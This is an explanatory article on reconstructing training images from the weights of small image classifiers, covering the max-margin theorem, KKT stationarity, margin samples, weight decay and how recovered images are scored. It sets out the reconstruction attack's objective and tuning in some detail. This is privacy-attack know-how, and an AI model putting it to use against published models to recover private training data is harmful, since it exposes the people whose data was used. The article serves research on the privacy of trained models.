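# Why weight decay makes training samples more vulnerable to reconstruction: margin samples, regularisation and memorisation

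## What are weight decay, the margin and training-data reconstruction?

Training-data reconstruction is the recovery of training examples from a trained machine-learning model. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) recovered dozens of recognisable photographs and handwritten digits from small image classifiers, using only the networks' weights. Weight decay is a standard penalty on large weights, used to keep a network from fitting its training set too closely. In *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023) found that it often increased both the number and the quality of the training images recovered. This is surprising, because a penalty on large weights would seem to leave a network less room for the details of individual images.

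Whether the finding really conflicts with the usual view of weight decay depends on what a network must store to fit its data.

### Classifiers, loss and weight decay

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns a label. The simplest kind sorts inputs into two classes, +1 and −1. A neural network does this by computing a number Φ(θ; x) from the input x and its weights θ, which are adjustable numbers. A positive output means class +1 and a negative output means class −1. Haim and colleagues trained networks to distinguish vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel colour photographs, and odd from even digits in MNIST, a collection of handwritten numerals. Their standard network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and was often trained on only 500 images.

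Training adjusts θ to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training samples. The usual choice for two classes is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−q)), where q is the label times the output. The loss is about 0.69 for a sample with q = 0 and about 0.007 for one with q = 5, and it never reaches exactly zero for any finite q. Gradient descent computes the direction in which the total loss rises fastest as the weights change, takes a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats. Haim and colleagues trained for a million of these steps.

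Weight decay adds a second term. In the form that Buzaglo and colleagues use, training minimises

Σᵢ ℓ(Φ(θ; xᵢ), yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

where ℓ is the loss on one sample, yᵢ is the label of sample xᵢ, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the penalty is λθ, so a gradient step of size η shrinks every weight by the factor 1 − ηλ, apart from whatever the data contribute. Hence the name. The first term is a sum over samples. Much software averages instead, and a λ chosen for an average over 500 samples corresponds to a λ 500 times larger in this formula.

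*Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026) cites, among the origins of weight decay, a 1991 paper by Anders Krogh and John Hertz, *A simple weight decay can improve generalization*. That is still the textbook expectation. Generalisation is performance on data the network has not seen. A network overfits when it learns peculiarities of the training set that do not carry over to new data. A function that bends sharply to fit one odd sample generally needs large weights, which weight decay penalises.

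In the networks that matter for reconstruction, larger weights can also lower the loss without changing any predicted label. These networks are homogeneous, which means that multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L, for some fixed L. As Haim and colleagues note, this covers essentially any fully connected or convolutional network built from ReLU units (units that output the larger of zero and their input), as long as it has no skip connections and no bias terms after the first layer. Their standard network has three layers of weights, so L = 3, and doubling every weight multiplies the output by eight. The output keeps its sign, so the predicted labels stay the same, but the logistic loss falls on every correctly classified sample. Without weight decay, a network that already classifies everything correctly can therefore keep lowering its loss by increasing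 its weights. With weight decay, the weights stop growing when any further drop in the loss would be outweighed by the added penalty for a longer θ.

### The margin

The decision boundary of a two-class network is the set of inputs at which its output is zero. The output margin of a sample is its label times the output, yΦ(θ; x), which is positive when the network classifies the sample correctly. With more than two classes, the network gives each class a score, and the output margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. A margin sample is a training sample whose output margin equals, or nearly equals, the smallest in the training set. If the network classifies every training sample correctly, the margin samples are the ones it classifies least confidently.

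"Margin" can also mean the distance from a point to the decision boundary. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) defines this distance as the smallest displacement of the input, measured in pixel space, that makes two class scores tie. For a linear classifier, the distance is the output divided by the length of the weight vector, so both kinds of margin put the samples in the same order, but for a neural network they can order them differently.

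For example, the network Φ(x) = 10·max(0, x) − max(0, −x) has one input, two hidden units and a boundary at x = 0. Point A, at x = 0.2 with label +1, has an output of 2, so its output margin is 2 and its distance to the boundary is 0.2. Point B, at x = −1 with label −1, has an output of −1, so its output margin is 1 and its distance is 1. B is the margin sample because its output margin is smaller, even though it is five times as far from the boundary as A. This happens because the function is ten times as steep on A's side of the boundary as on B's.

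The equations behind reconstruction use only the output margin, which anyone with the network and the sample can compute easily. The exact distance from a sample to the decision boundary is intractable to compute for a deep network, as *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) points out. Training does not directly maximise this distance either. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) observes that training usually optimises the boundary at the network's output, and that this need not produce a wide gap among the inputs. The reconstruction papers do not always distinguish the output margin from the distance. Buzaglo and colleagues plot image quality against "distance from the decision boundary", but the quantity on the axis is the output margin.

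Raw output margins also need care in comparisons between networks. In a homogeneous network they grow in proportion to ‖θ‖^L, as *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) explains. Weight decay changes ‖θ‖, so a smaller output margin under weight decay may reflect only a smaller weight norm. The relevant comparison is which samples have the smallest margin in each network, and how many.

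### Support vectors

The linear support vector machine shows most clearly why a classifier's weights should carry a trace of its least confident samples. It classifies by the sign of w·x + b, where w is a weight vector and b a constant, and it chooses the boundary that keeps the nearest training points as far away as possible. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this as maximising the minimum margin. If the smallest output margin is fixed at 1, the smallest distance is 1/‖w‖, so the task is to find the shortest w that satisfies yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every sample. This means minimising ½‖w‖², and weight decay penalises the same squared length.

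The solution, which lecture notes from TU Delft derive, has the form

w = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0.

The αᵢ are multipliers. Many papers write them as λᵢ, which is easy to confuse with the strength of weight decay. Most of the multipliers are zero. Only samples with an output margin of exactly 1, called support vectors, can have a positive multiplier.

Suppose the positive samples are (1, 0) and (4, 3) and the negative samples are (−1, 0) and (−5, 2). The best boundary is the vertical line halfway between (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with w = (1, 0) and b = 0. Those two points each have multiplier ½, which gives w = ½(1, 0) − ½(−1, 0) = (1, 0). The two outer points have multiplier zero. Deleting them and retraining leaves w unchanged, so someone who holds the weights cannot tell from w exactly where they were.

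The weighted sum does not determine the support vectors either. If they were (1, 3) and (−1, 3), the sum would still be (1, 0). A linear classifier for images has only as many weights as one image has pixel values, far too few to determine several images. A neural network has many more weights, and for homogeneous networks a theorem about gradient descent gives a similar weighted sum, with the network's gradients at the training samples in place of the samples. Reconstruction starts from that sum. Refael and colleagues note the irony that the attack exploits the tendency towards large margins, which theorists usually credit with good generalisation.

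### Three senses of memorisation, three attacks

Buzaglo and colleagues observe that there is no agreed definition of memorisation. Researchers use the term in at least three senses, and the puzzle about weight decay looks different in each.

In learning theory, memorisation usually means that a network labels a sample correctly only because the sample was in the training set. *SoK*, a survey of reconstruction attacks (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gives Vitaly Feldman's formal definition. A sample's memorisation score is the probability that a model labels it correctly after training on the full set, minus the probability after training on the set without that sample. If 95% of models classify a picture of a blurred truck correctly when trained with it, and 20% do when trained without it, the picture scores 0.75. This sense of memorisation is the closest to overfitting, although Feldman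 also showed that some memorisation of labels is necessary for nearly optimal generalisation.

A model can also reveal that a sample was in its training set, regardless of how it labels the sample. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record and tries to determine whether the model was trained on it. According to the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST (2025), one widely used version checks whether the model's loss on the record falls below a threshold, typically the average loss on the training samples. Confirming membership can itself cause harm, for instance when the training set consists of patients with a rare disease.

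In the third sense of memorisation, the weights contain enough information about a training image for someone to reconstruct it without having seen it. Evidence for this came late because demonstrating it requires an actual reconstruction. Wen and colleagues describe membership inference as a decision problem and reconstruction as a search problem. Anyone who recovers a training image also knows that it was in the training set, but being able to infer membership does not imply being able to reconstruct the image. A high score on Feldman's measure does not guarantee that the pixels are recoverable either, so a regulariser could in principle reduce memorisation of labels while leaving more information about certain images in the weights.

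Model inversion is an older, related method that searches for an input that the network assigns to a class with high confidence. The result can resemble a person when each class is one person's face, but it is a blur when a class contains thousands of different animals. Haim and colleagues ran inversion and reconstruction on the same networks. In a toy problem with 20 training points in the plane, inversion found 7 of them and reconstruction found all 20. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, inversion produced noisy or blurry class representatives. Wen and colleagues count inversion as a kind of reconstruction, whereas NIST, like Haim and colleagues, stresses that inversion cannot directly return training data. The finding about weight decay concerns reconstruction in the strict sense of recovering particular training images.

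### What the attacker holds

A threat model states what an attacker knows and can do. In this line of work, the attacker has the final weights and the architecture (white-box access). The attacker does not have the training images, their labels or their number, though a rough upper bound on the number is useful. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum, 2026) makes the same assumptions and adds that the attacker knows the type of training algorithm but sees no intermediate state of training. The attacker may also have a prior, which is some advance knowledge of the data. In the original experiments, this was the permitted range of pixel values.

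Anyone who downloads a published model meets these conditions. Haim and colleagues give the example of a medical device that contains a network trained on patient records. Someone who can only query a model over the internet has black-box access and does not meet the conditions, unless a separate attack first extracts the weights. Other reconstruction attacks require much more. One recovers a single missing sample, but works only if the attacker already knows every other training sample. Attacks on federated learning, in which many parties train a model jointly, rely on the gradients the parties exchange.

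### When a recovered image counts

Recovered images are never perfect copies, so researchers need a rule for deciding which ones count. Most of this literature uses the structural similarity index, SSIM, which compares two images by brightness, contrast and pattern. For one small window of the two images it is

(2μ₁μ₂ + C)(2σ₁₂ + D) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + C)(σ₁² + σ₂² + D))

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean pixel values, σ₁² and σ₂² the variances, σ₁₂ the covariance, and C and D small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. The score for the whole image is the average over windows. Identical images score 1, unrelated ones come out near 0, and negative scores are possible.

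Buzaglo and colleagues call a reconstruction good if its SSIM with a training image exceeds 0.4, a threshold they describe as a "simple rule of thumb". When they inspected the pairs by eye, almost all of those above 0.4 looked alike. Some pairs below 0.4 did too, so the count misses some real recoveries. They considered LPIPS, a similarity measure built on an image classifier, but doubted that it would do better than SSIM because the classifier was trained on much larger images than CIFAR-10's. Habani and colleagues still used the 0.4 threshold in 2026. A fixed threshold is good enough for comparing networks under the same procedure, as an experiment on weight decay does, but it is a weak basis for estimating what share of a training set has leaked.

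Wen and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty, which is that an attacker couldn't identify the reconstructions the way Haim and colleagues did. Haim and colleagues ran their search 100 times with different settings, each time with twice as many candidates as training images, so a network with 500 training images yields 100,000 candidates. They then used the training set to find the candidates closest to each real image. An attacker doesn't have the training set and would still have to pick out the real images from among the candidates.

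## How can training samples be recovered from a classifier's weights?

The weight vector of a support vector machine is a weighted sum of the training samples that the machine classifies least confidently, because training finds the shortest vector that separates the classes. Training a neural network without weight decay only lowers the loss and does not explicitly minimise the length of the weights. In homogeneous networks, gradient descent still moves the weights towards the same form, and Haim and colleagues based their attack on this.

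### Why the least confident samples take over

Consider gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under the logistic loss, the weights change at the rate

dθ/dt = Σᵢ gᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ), with gᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(qᵢ)).

Here qᵢ is the output margin of sample i, and ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ) is the gradient of the network's output on xᵢ with respect to its weights. Each entry of the gradient gives the change in that output per unit change in one weight. At every moment, the weights move along a weighted sum of these gradients over the training samples, in which samples with smaller output margins get larger coefficients gᵢ.

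This inequality grows as training goes on. If two samples have output margins of 1 and 2, the less confident one pulls on the weights about 2.3 times as hard as the other. Doubling all the weights of a three-layer network multiplies its outputs by eight, so the margins become 8 and 16, and the ratio of the two pulls rises to about 3,000. Since gradient flow keeps lengthening the weight vector once the network classifies every sample correctly, the margin samples eventually account for nearly all of the change in the weights. If the direction of θ also settles, θ grows along that direction, so it must be proportional to a weighted sum of gradients at the margin samples.

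### The max-margin theorem

That argument is only a sketch, since it assumes that the direction settles. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, and Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, supplied the proof. Their combined theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The network is homogeneous.
- The loss is the logistic loss or another with a similar exponential tail.
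- Training follows gradient flow.
- At some time the total loss falls below a threshold that guarantees that every training sample is on the correct side of the boundary.

For the logistic loss, the threshold is ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the loss of a single sample lying exactly on the boundary. (Haim and colleagues print the threshold as 1. That value is right for the exponential loss, but a sample with a logistic loss of 0.9 is misclassified.)

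Under these assumptions the loss tends to zero and the length of θ tends to infinity, so the weights themselves never converge. Their direction θ/‖θ‖ does. It converges to the direction of a KKT point of the following max-margin problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training sample i.

A KKT point satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the first-order conditions for a solution of a constrained optimisation problem. The problem here is called "max-margin" because finding the shortest weights that keep every training sample's output margin at least 1 is equivalent to finding the weight direction that maximises the smallest margin for a given weight length. Many directions classify the training set correctly, but gradient flow on these networks converges only to those that satisfy the KKT conditions, which is known as the implicit bias of gradient descent.

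Lyu and Li showed that any direction to which the weights keep returning is the direction of a KKT point. They could not rule out that the weights circle forever without settling on one direction, and they constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which gradient flow does this. Ji and Telgarsky ruled out such circling for networks built from the usual components, including ReLU, convolutional and max-pooling layers.

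The theorem guarantees only a KKT point, which is the global solution for a linear classifier but need not be for a deep network. Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct cases where gradient descent misses the largest possible margin. This doesn't affect the attack, which needs only the KKT conditions. A more important limitation is that, for ReLU networks, Lyu and Li's proof covers only gradient flow. Their version for ordinary gradient descent, which takes steps of finite size, requires a smooth network, and ReLU networks are not smooth. Haim and colleagues trained ReLU networks with finite steps for a finite time, so for them the theorem was a strong hint that the conditions would hold approximately.

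### The four KKT conditions

Each training sample i has a multiplier αᵢ. A weight vector θ is a KKT point if some choice of multipliers satisfies all of these:

1. Stationarity: θ = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)
2. Primal feasibility: yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i
3. Dual feasibility: αᵢ ≥ 0 for every i
4. Complementary slackness: αᵢ = 0 whenever yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) ≠ 1

Stationarity means that the forces on each weight cancel. Minimising ½‖θ‖² pulls every weight towards zero with a force equal in size to the weight, and the constraints together must push back equally hard. Primal feasibility requires the network to classify every sample correctly with an output margin of at least 1. Dual feasibility means that each sample's constraint can push the weights only in the direction that increases that sample's margin.

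The weights depend only on the gradients at the margin samples. Any other sample has an output margin above 1, so a small change in the weights would not violate its constraint. By complementary slackness, its multiplier is therefore zero, and its term drops out of the stationarity condition.

A network with four weights is small enough to check by hand. Let

Φ(x) = a·max(0, wx) − b·max(0, −ux),

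with positive training samples at x = 2 and x = 3 and a negative one at x = −1. The shortest weights that satisfy the constraints are a = w = 1/√2 and b = u = 1. The outputs are then 1 at x = 2, 1.5 at x = 3 and −1 at x = −1, so the samples at 2 and −1 are on the margin and the sample at 3 is not. The multipliers are ½ for x = 2, 1 for x = −1 and 0 for x = 3. In the equation for a, for instance, the gradient at x = 2 is 2w, and ½ × 2w = w = a, as stationarity requires. If the sample at 3 moved to 5, or disappeared, the same four weights would still satisfy every condition.

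Lyu and Li show that if a smooth network's weights converge in direction, the limit is the max-margin solution of a linear support vector machine whose inputs are the network's gradients at the training samples, rather than the samples themselves.

### Where the images are

The gradients contain the training images in a very direct way. Take one unit j in the first hidden layer, with a weight for every pixel. The gradient of the output with respect to those weights, at image xᵢ, is the image itself multiplied by a single number sᵢⱼ, which measures how strongly the output depends on that unit and is zero if the image does not activate it. The part of the stationarity condition that concerns unit j therefore reads

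wⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ xᵢ.

Each first-layer unit's weight vector is a weighted sum of the margin images. A layer of 1,000 units therefore contains 1,000 sums, each combining the images in different proportions, and reconstruction means recovering the individual images from them.

Haim and colleagues displayed the first-layer weights of their networks as pictures to see whether any of the blends consisted mostly of one image. At most three or four of the 1,000 weight vectors resembled a training image, whereas the attack on the same networks recovered dozens.

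Bias terms in the first layer also help recover samples. In the four-weight network above, which has no biases, stationarity fixes only the product of a sample's multiplier and its position. A point at x = 4 with multiplier ¼ would fit the weights as well as the true point at 2 with multiplier ½. The gradient for a bias term is sᵢⱼ, without the factor xᵢ, so first-layer biases add equations that changing the multiplier and position in this way would violate. Haim and colleagues kept biases in the first layer, where they leave the network homogeneous.

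### Turning stationarity into an attack

The attacker knows θ and the architecture and can therefore compute ∇Φ(θ; x) for any input x. The unknowns are the training inputs and their multipliers. Haim and colleagues start with m candidate inputs made of random noise, each with a random multiplier between 0 and 1, and adjust them to minimise

‖θ − Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)‖² + 5 Σᵢ max(−αᵢ, 0) + (prior),

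where the sums run over the m candidates. The first term is zero when the candidates satisfy stationarity exactly. The second penalises negative multipliers. The prior, in the image experiments, penalises pixel values outside the range from −1 to 1. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and gradient descent now changes the inputs where in training it changed the weights.

The objective leaves out primal feasibility and complementary slackness because both refer to an output margin of exactly 1, which holds only after rescaling the weights by an unknown factor. Stationarity still holds after rescaling. If θ satisfies it with multipliers αᵢ, then cθ satisfies it with multipliers c^(2−L)αᵢ, which are still non-negative. For example, doubling the weights of a three-layer network halves the multipliers.

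The attacker does not know the number of training samples n either, but an upper bound is enough, because the attack can use any number of candidates m ≥ 2n. Surplus candidates can take a multiplier of zero, or several can converge to the same training sample and share its multiplier. The attacker does not need to guess the labels, since the attack assigns +1 to half of the candidates and −1 to the other half. Each half has at least n candidates, enough to cover all the training samples of that class however unbalanced the training set was.

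The objective is hard to minimise directly because the gradient of a ReLU network contains the derivative of the ReLU, a step function that is flat almost everywhere and so provides no gradient for the optimiser. Haim and colleagues replace the step with a smooth S-shaped curve. They also push multipliers above a small positive floor, which helps more candidates converge to margin samples. The steepness of the curve, the height of the floor, the learning rate and the scale of the initial noise all need tuning, which is why they did 100 runs per network. A run of 100,000 iterations with 1,000 candidates took about half an hour on one graphics processor, so 100 runs would take about 50 hours for one small classifier.

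### Equations and unknowns

The stationarity condition gives one equation per weight. An attack with m candidate images of d pixel values each has m(d + 1) unknowns, since every candidate also has a multiplier. For colour images with 3,072 pixel values, the standard network has about 4.07 million weights, and therefore as many equations, while an attack with 1,000 candidates has only about 3.07 million unknowns. Haim and colleagues give this surplus of equations as an intuitive reason to expect that the weights hold enough information for reconstruction.

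Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, use the same count to explain why larger training sets are harder to attack: when there are more unknowns than equations, the system is underdetermined and recovery is impossible in general. The count is only a rough guide, because Haim and colleagues recovered some images from a network of the same size trained on 1,000 images, where an attack with 2,000 candidates has about 6.1 million unknowns. Non-margin samples contribute nothing to the weights, so the equations can have far fewer than m images to determine.

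Having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee recovery, because many of the equations may repeat the same information. Shen and colleagues show that only the sum Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ can be recovered from a two-layer linear network, however many weights it has. The equations for a ReLU network can also have false solutions, as Haim and colleagues acknowledged when they wrote that it was not entirely clear why their search finds actual training samples.

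### What the attack recovered

The clearest demonstration uses two-dimensional data. Haim and colleagues placed 20 points on a circle with alternating labels, trained a three-layer network with 1,000 units per layer to classify them, and ran the attack with 100 random starting points and no prior. Some candidates settled on the training points, covering all 20 with a little noise, and others ended up elsewhere. The researchers then discarded every candidate with a multiplier below 5 and merged near-duplicates, which left a set of points close to the original dataset. This clean-up did not use the true points, although the researchers could see them when they chose the thresholds.

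Haim and colleagues trained one network on 500 MNIST digits and another on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. Both networks labelled every training image correctly. On new images, the digit classifier was right 88.0% of the time and the photograph classifier 77.6%, compared with about 50% for guessing. These scores are modest, but they show that both networks had learned something general about the classes. For each network, the researchers display the 45 best reconstructions beside the matching training images. Each pair shows the same picture, though the reconstructions contain some noise that the researchers could not fully explain. They suggest that the search may have been too hard to solve exactly, or that training had stopped before reaching a KKT point.

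The paper describes recovering a large portion of the training set. Buzaglo and colleagues later obtained 40 good reconstructions from a two-class network trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images, or 8% of the training set. The share depends heavily on the size of that set. When moderately wide networks were trained on only 10 images, all 10 could be recovered. The recovered images are mostly margin samples, as the theory predicts.

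### What the training had to look like

These results came from networks trained in an unusual way. Haim and colleagues trained for a million epochs, or passes through the training set, and used the whole set for every step. The training loss on the CIFAR-10 network ended at about 0.000004. They also initialised the first layer with random weights of standard deviation 0.0001. The usual method, Kaiming He initialisation, gives a standard deviation of about 0.026 for a layer with 3,072 inputs, which is roughly 250 times larger.

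Small initial weights matter because the theorem describes a limit that training approaches extremely slowly. Lyu and Li proved that, for a network with L layers, the length of the weight vector grows like the L-th root of the logarithm of training time. Doubling the length in a three-layer network therefore requires multiplying the logarithm by eight, which means raising the training time to the eighth power. As a result, the random noise in the initial weights remains a noticeable part of the weights for any realistic training time, and this noise is not a blend of training images. Starting with almost no noise in the first layer, where the blends are, avoids much of the problem.

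Haim and colleagues offer a related explanation, conjecturing that a small initialisation speeds up convergence to the direction of the KKT point. Buzaglo and colleagues note that a proof of this exists for diagonal linear networks, a much simpler kind of model, but they offer only experimental support for it in the networks under attack.

The attack did much worse on networks with standard initialisation in every layer. Haim and colleagues tried it on such networks trained on just 10 and 50 images, and reported lower-quality reconstructions but "a strong signal" that some matched training samples. Buzaglo and colleagues state the limitation more strongly, writing that models with standard initialisation did not yield reconstructed samples. An attack that depends on a non-standard initialisation threatens few real networks, and Buzaglo and colleagues began studying weight decay while trying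 to understand this drawback.

Several other departures from the theory had little effect on the reconstructions. Networks trained for 10,000 epochs instead of a million gave reconstructions of similar quality, even though the MNIST network still misclassified some of its training images, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The attack also worked on a network trained with batches of 50 images, and on one with bias terms in all hidden layers, which make the network non-homogeneous.

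Conversely, the theorem covers homogeneous convolutional networks, yet Haim and colleagues could not get the attack to work on them. So the theorem's assumptions are neither necessary nor sufficient for the attack to succeed in practice. Success seems to depend on whether the finished weights come close enough to satisfying stationarity and whether the search can then find a solution. The theorem guarantees neither for a network trained for a finite time.

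According to *ImpMIA* (2025), which uses the KKT conditions for membership inference, reconstruction attacks of this family had also been limited to training sets of up to a few thousand examples and to simple models, mostly fully connected ones.

### Matching candidates to originals

Haim and colleagues used the true training set to sort their candidates, which numbered 100,000 for a network trained on 500 images. They first stretched each candidate to the normal brightness range. Then, for each training image, they found the candidate that correlated best with it, averaged that candidate with all others whose correlation was at least 0.9 times as high, and computed the SSIM between the average and the training image. Buzaglo and colleagues followed much the same protocol and note that averaging several candidates improves visual quality.

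The procedure thus uses the true image twice, to find the right candidates and to choose which ones to average. The published pictures are somewhat better than any single output of the search, but an attacker, who lacks the true image, could not produce them this way.

Picking the best of 100,000 candidates for each image could also produce resemblances by chance, but the results suggest that chance is not the main explanation. Random matches would be as common for confidently classified images as for margin samples, whereas good reconstructions are more common for margin samples. The procedure gives sound evidence that the weights contain training images, but it overstates what an attacker would obtain.

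In *Training Data Reconstruction*, Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024) ran Buzaglo and colleagues' attack and picked out five natural-looking reconstructions. Four were among the ten closest matches to real training images. The other ranked 51st and did not resemble its nearest training image, but an attacker could not have known this from the picture alone. They also found that the attack needs a carefully tuned scale for the initial noise. With ordinary random noise, at most three outputs looked like natural images, and even those were very noisy.

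Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, observe that an attacker could feasibly look through thousands of small images by eye, though this would be slow. They also observe that candidates resembling training samples tend to cluster together, and they propose an automatic method based on this. They grouped 50,000 candidates from a network trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images, took one representative from each of the 150 largest clusters, and only then checked the representatives against the training set. A considerable number passed the 0.4 threshold, and the result held over a wide range of numbers of clusters. Clustering gives an attacker a much shorter list that contains real training images, but it does not show which ones are real.

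## Which training samples come back?

Since only margin samples contribute to the weights at a KKT point, Haim and colleagues expected to recover only those samples. No network reaches a KKT point in finite time, so they tested the prediction by experiment.

### SSIM against output margin

For each trained network, Haim and colleagues plotted one point per training image. The horizontal position is the network's output on that image, and the vertical position is the highest SSIM of any reconstruction of it. If a two-class network labels every training image correctly, one class lies to the right of zero and the other to the left, with an empty strip between them. The margin samples lie along the edges of this strip. Buzaglo and colleagues plot the output margin instead, which puts both classes on the same side of zero.

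Training keeps increasing the norm of the weights, which pushes the edges of the strip beyond −1 and 1. In a CIFAR-10 network that Habani and colleagues took from Haim and colleagues, the smallest output margin was 9.56.

Every point has some height because at least one of the many candidates will usually look slightly like any given image. The test is whether the points above 0.4 cluster at the edges of the strip.

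In the eight CIFAR-10 networks that Haim and colleagues plotted, the good reconstructions came from samples on the margin. All eight networks classified their training images perfectly and scored between 72% and 79% on new ones. Four had the standard two hidden layers of 1,000 units and differed only in whether they were trained on 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 images. The other four were trained on 500 images and varied in architecture. One was narrower, two were deeper, and one had bias terms in all hidden layers, which made it non-homogeneous. The good reconstructions came from margin samples in the non-homogeneous network too. Larger training sets made reconstruction harder.

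The pattern also held when the network was trained in small batches, and when it was trained for 10,000 epochs instead of a million. After the shorter training, the recovered samples were only approximately on the margin. This is expected because margin samples come to dominate the weights gradually, so samples slightly off the margin can still affect the weights if training stops early.

These plots show only which samples this kind of attack can recover. Such an attack cannot find an image that contributes nothing to the weighted sum, even if the weights hold information about it in some other form. Haim and colleagues asked whether a better method might recover samples off the margin. Habani and colleagues found the same margin pattern under three different optimisers, but their attacks also rely on stationarity conditions, so their result does not resolve the question.

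### Networks with more classes

If only margin samples are recoverable, networks with more of them should leak more training data. Buzaglo and colleagues offered this to explain why classifiers with many classes were easier to attack.

Buzaglo and colleagues first had to extend the attack to more than two classes. With C classes, the max-margin problem requires the correct class's score to exceed each of the C − 1 rival scores by at least 1. Each of these constraints has its own multiplier, so 500 images have 500 multipliers with two classes and 4,500 with ten. An attack that searched for all the multipliers failed. Most of them are zero, however, because an image usually has its smallest lead over only one rival class. The researchers therefore gave each candidate a single multiplier and used the gradient of the correct score minus the highest rival score. For 1,000 candidates and ten classes,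 this reduces the number of multipliers from 9,000 to 1,000, and the attack worked.

Two networks were each trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images, one on two classes with 250 images per class and the other on all ten classes with 50 images per class. The ten-class network yielded 101 good reconstructions, compared with 40 from the two-class network. The ten-class network classified 32% of new images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

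A comparison between two networks is weak evidence, and these two also differed in learning rate (0.5 for ten classes and 0.01 for two). Buzaglo and colleagues also compared networks with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 classes. When the number of images per class was fixed, networks with more classes gave more good reconstructions, even though their training sets were larger and larger sets are normally harder to attack. When the total was fixed at 500 images, ten classes gave more than six times as many good reconstructions as two.

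That ratio differs from the one in the headline experiment, where 101 against 40 is a factor of about 2.5. Both comparisons use 500 CIFAR-10 images, and the paper does not explain the difference. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size. Habani and colleagues later found the same direction in networks trained on 500 images by gradient descent. The 30 best matches had an average SSIM of 0.38 with ten classes and 0.23 with two. With Muon, a newer optimiser, the two-class and ten-class scores were nearly equal.

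The explanation is less certain than the observation. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the same experiments, described the larger number of margin samples as a "possible intuitive explanation". The later paper omits "possible" but still calls it intuitive. Neither paper counts the margin samples for each number of classes, which would test the explanation directly. It is plausible because nine times as many constraints give each image more chances to have one that holds with equality. The number of equations can be ruled out as a cause, because nine extra outputs add only 9,000 weights to a network of about 4.07 million.

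In the class experiments, networks trained on 500 images in total gave about as many good reconstructions as networks with the same number of classes trained on 50 images per class. With two classes, for example, increasing the training set from 100 images to 500 hardly changed the number recovered. Buzaglo and colleagues hypothesise that a network needs a roughly fixed number of support vectors to fit its data, and that additional images mostly lie off the margin. This would explain why the recovered share falls as the training set grows, but they did not count the support vectors here either.

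### Width and the number of training images

Buzaglo and colleagues trained a grid of two-class networks to separate the effect of network size from that of training-set size. Each network had two hidden layers of equal width, from 5 to 1,000 units, and the training sets ranged from 10 to 500 CIFAR-10 images. They trained one set of networks with the logistic loss and another with a squared-error loss.

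Wider networks and smaller training sets made recovery easier. With 10 training images, the attack recovered all of them once the width exceeded about 10 units for classification and 50 for squared error. With 500 images, the attack recovered at most 8% of them (40 images) from any network in the grid.

Counting equations explains the results at the small end of the grid well. A network of width 10 gives about 30,800 equations, one for each weight, while ten colour images and their multipliers have about 30,700 unknowns. A network of width 5 gives only half as many equations, too few to determine ten images.

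The same count of equations and unknowns does not explain the 8% ceiling, because the widest networks have far more equations than 500 images have unknowns. The theory predicts a low yield if most of the 500 images are off the margin. Alternatively, the search may fail on larger problems. The grid of counts cannot separate these explanations because it does not include the number of samples on the margin in each network.

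Habani and colleagues varied the same factors for networks trained by gradient descent. They paired each training image with a different reconstruction and averaged the SSIM across the pairs. The average was about 0.30 for 50 or 100 training images and fell to about 0.10 for 500 and 0.09 for 1,000. Architecture also had a large effect. With 500 images, the 30 best matches averaged 0.18 for two hidden layers of 100 units, 0.23 for two layers of 1,000, and 0.42 for three layers of 1,000, 500 and 100. The three-layer network has fewer hidden units than the one with two layers of 1,000, so size alone cannot explain its higher score.

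These averages are not directly comparable with the counts from the grid. Buzaglo and colleagues obtained 40 images above 0.4 from a network with two layers of 1,000 units, whereas Habani and colleagues' 30 best matches for that architecture average well below 0.4. The two groups paired candidates with training images differently, and Buzaglo and colleagues averaged several candidates to make each reconstruction.

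### Recovery without a margin

Buzaglo and colleagues also trained regression networks, which predict a number instead of a class, on the same vehicle and animal photographs, labelled −1 and 1. Under a squared-error loss, an output of 3 on an image labelled 1 is an error of 2, whereas a classifier with that output would be confidently correct. Training therefore doesn't push outputs further from zero than the labels, so the output margin is not meaningful for these networks.

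They trained these networks with weight decay, which gives a stationarity condition that does not depend on the max-margin theorem. The attack recovered large portions of the training sets under squared error and two other regression losses. They plotted reconstruction quality against each image's loss instead of the output margin, and images with high loss were easier to reconstruct.

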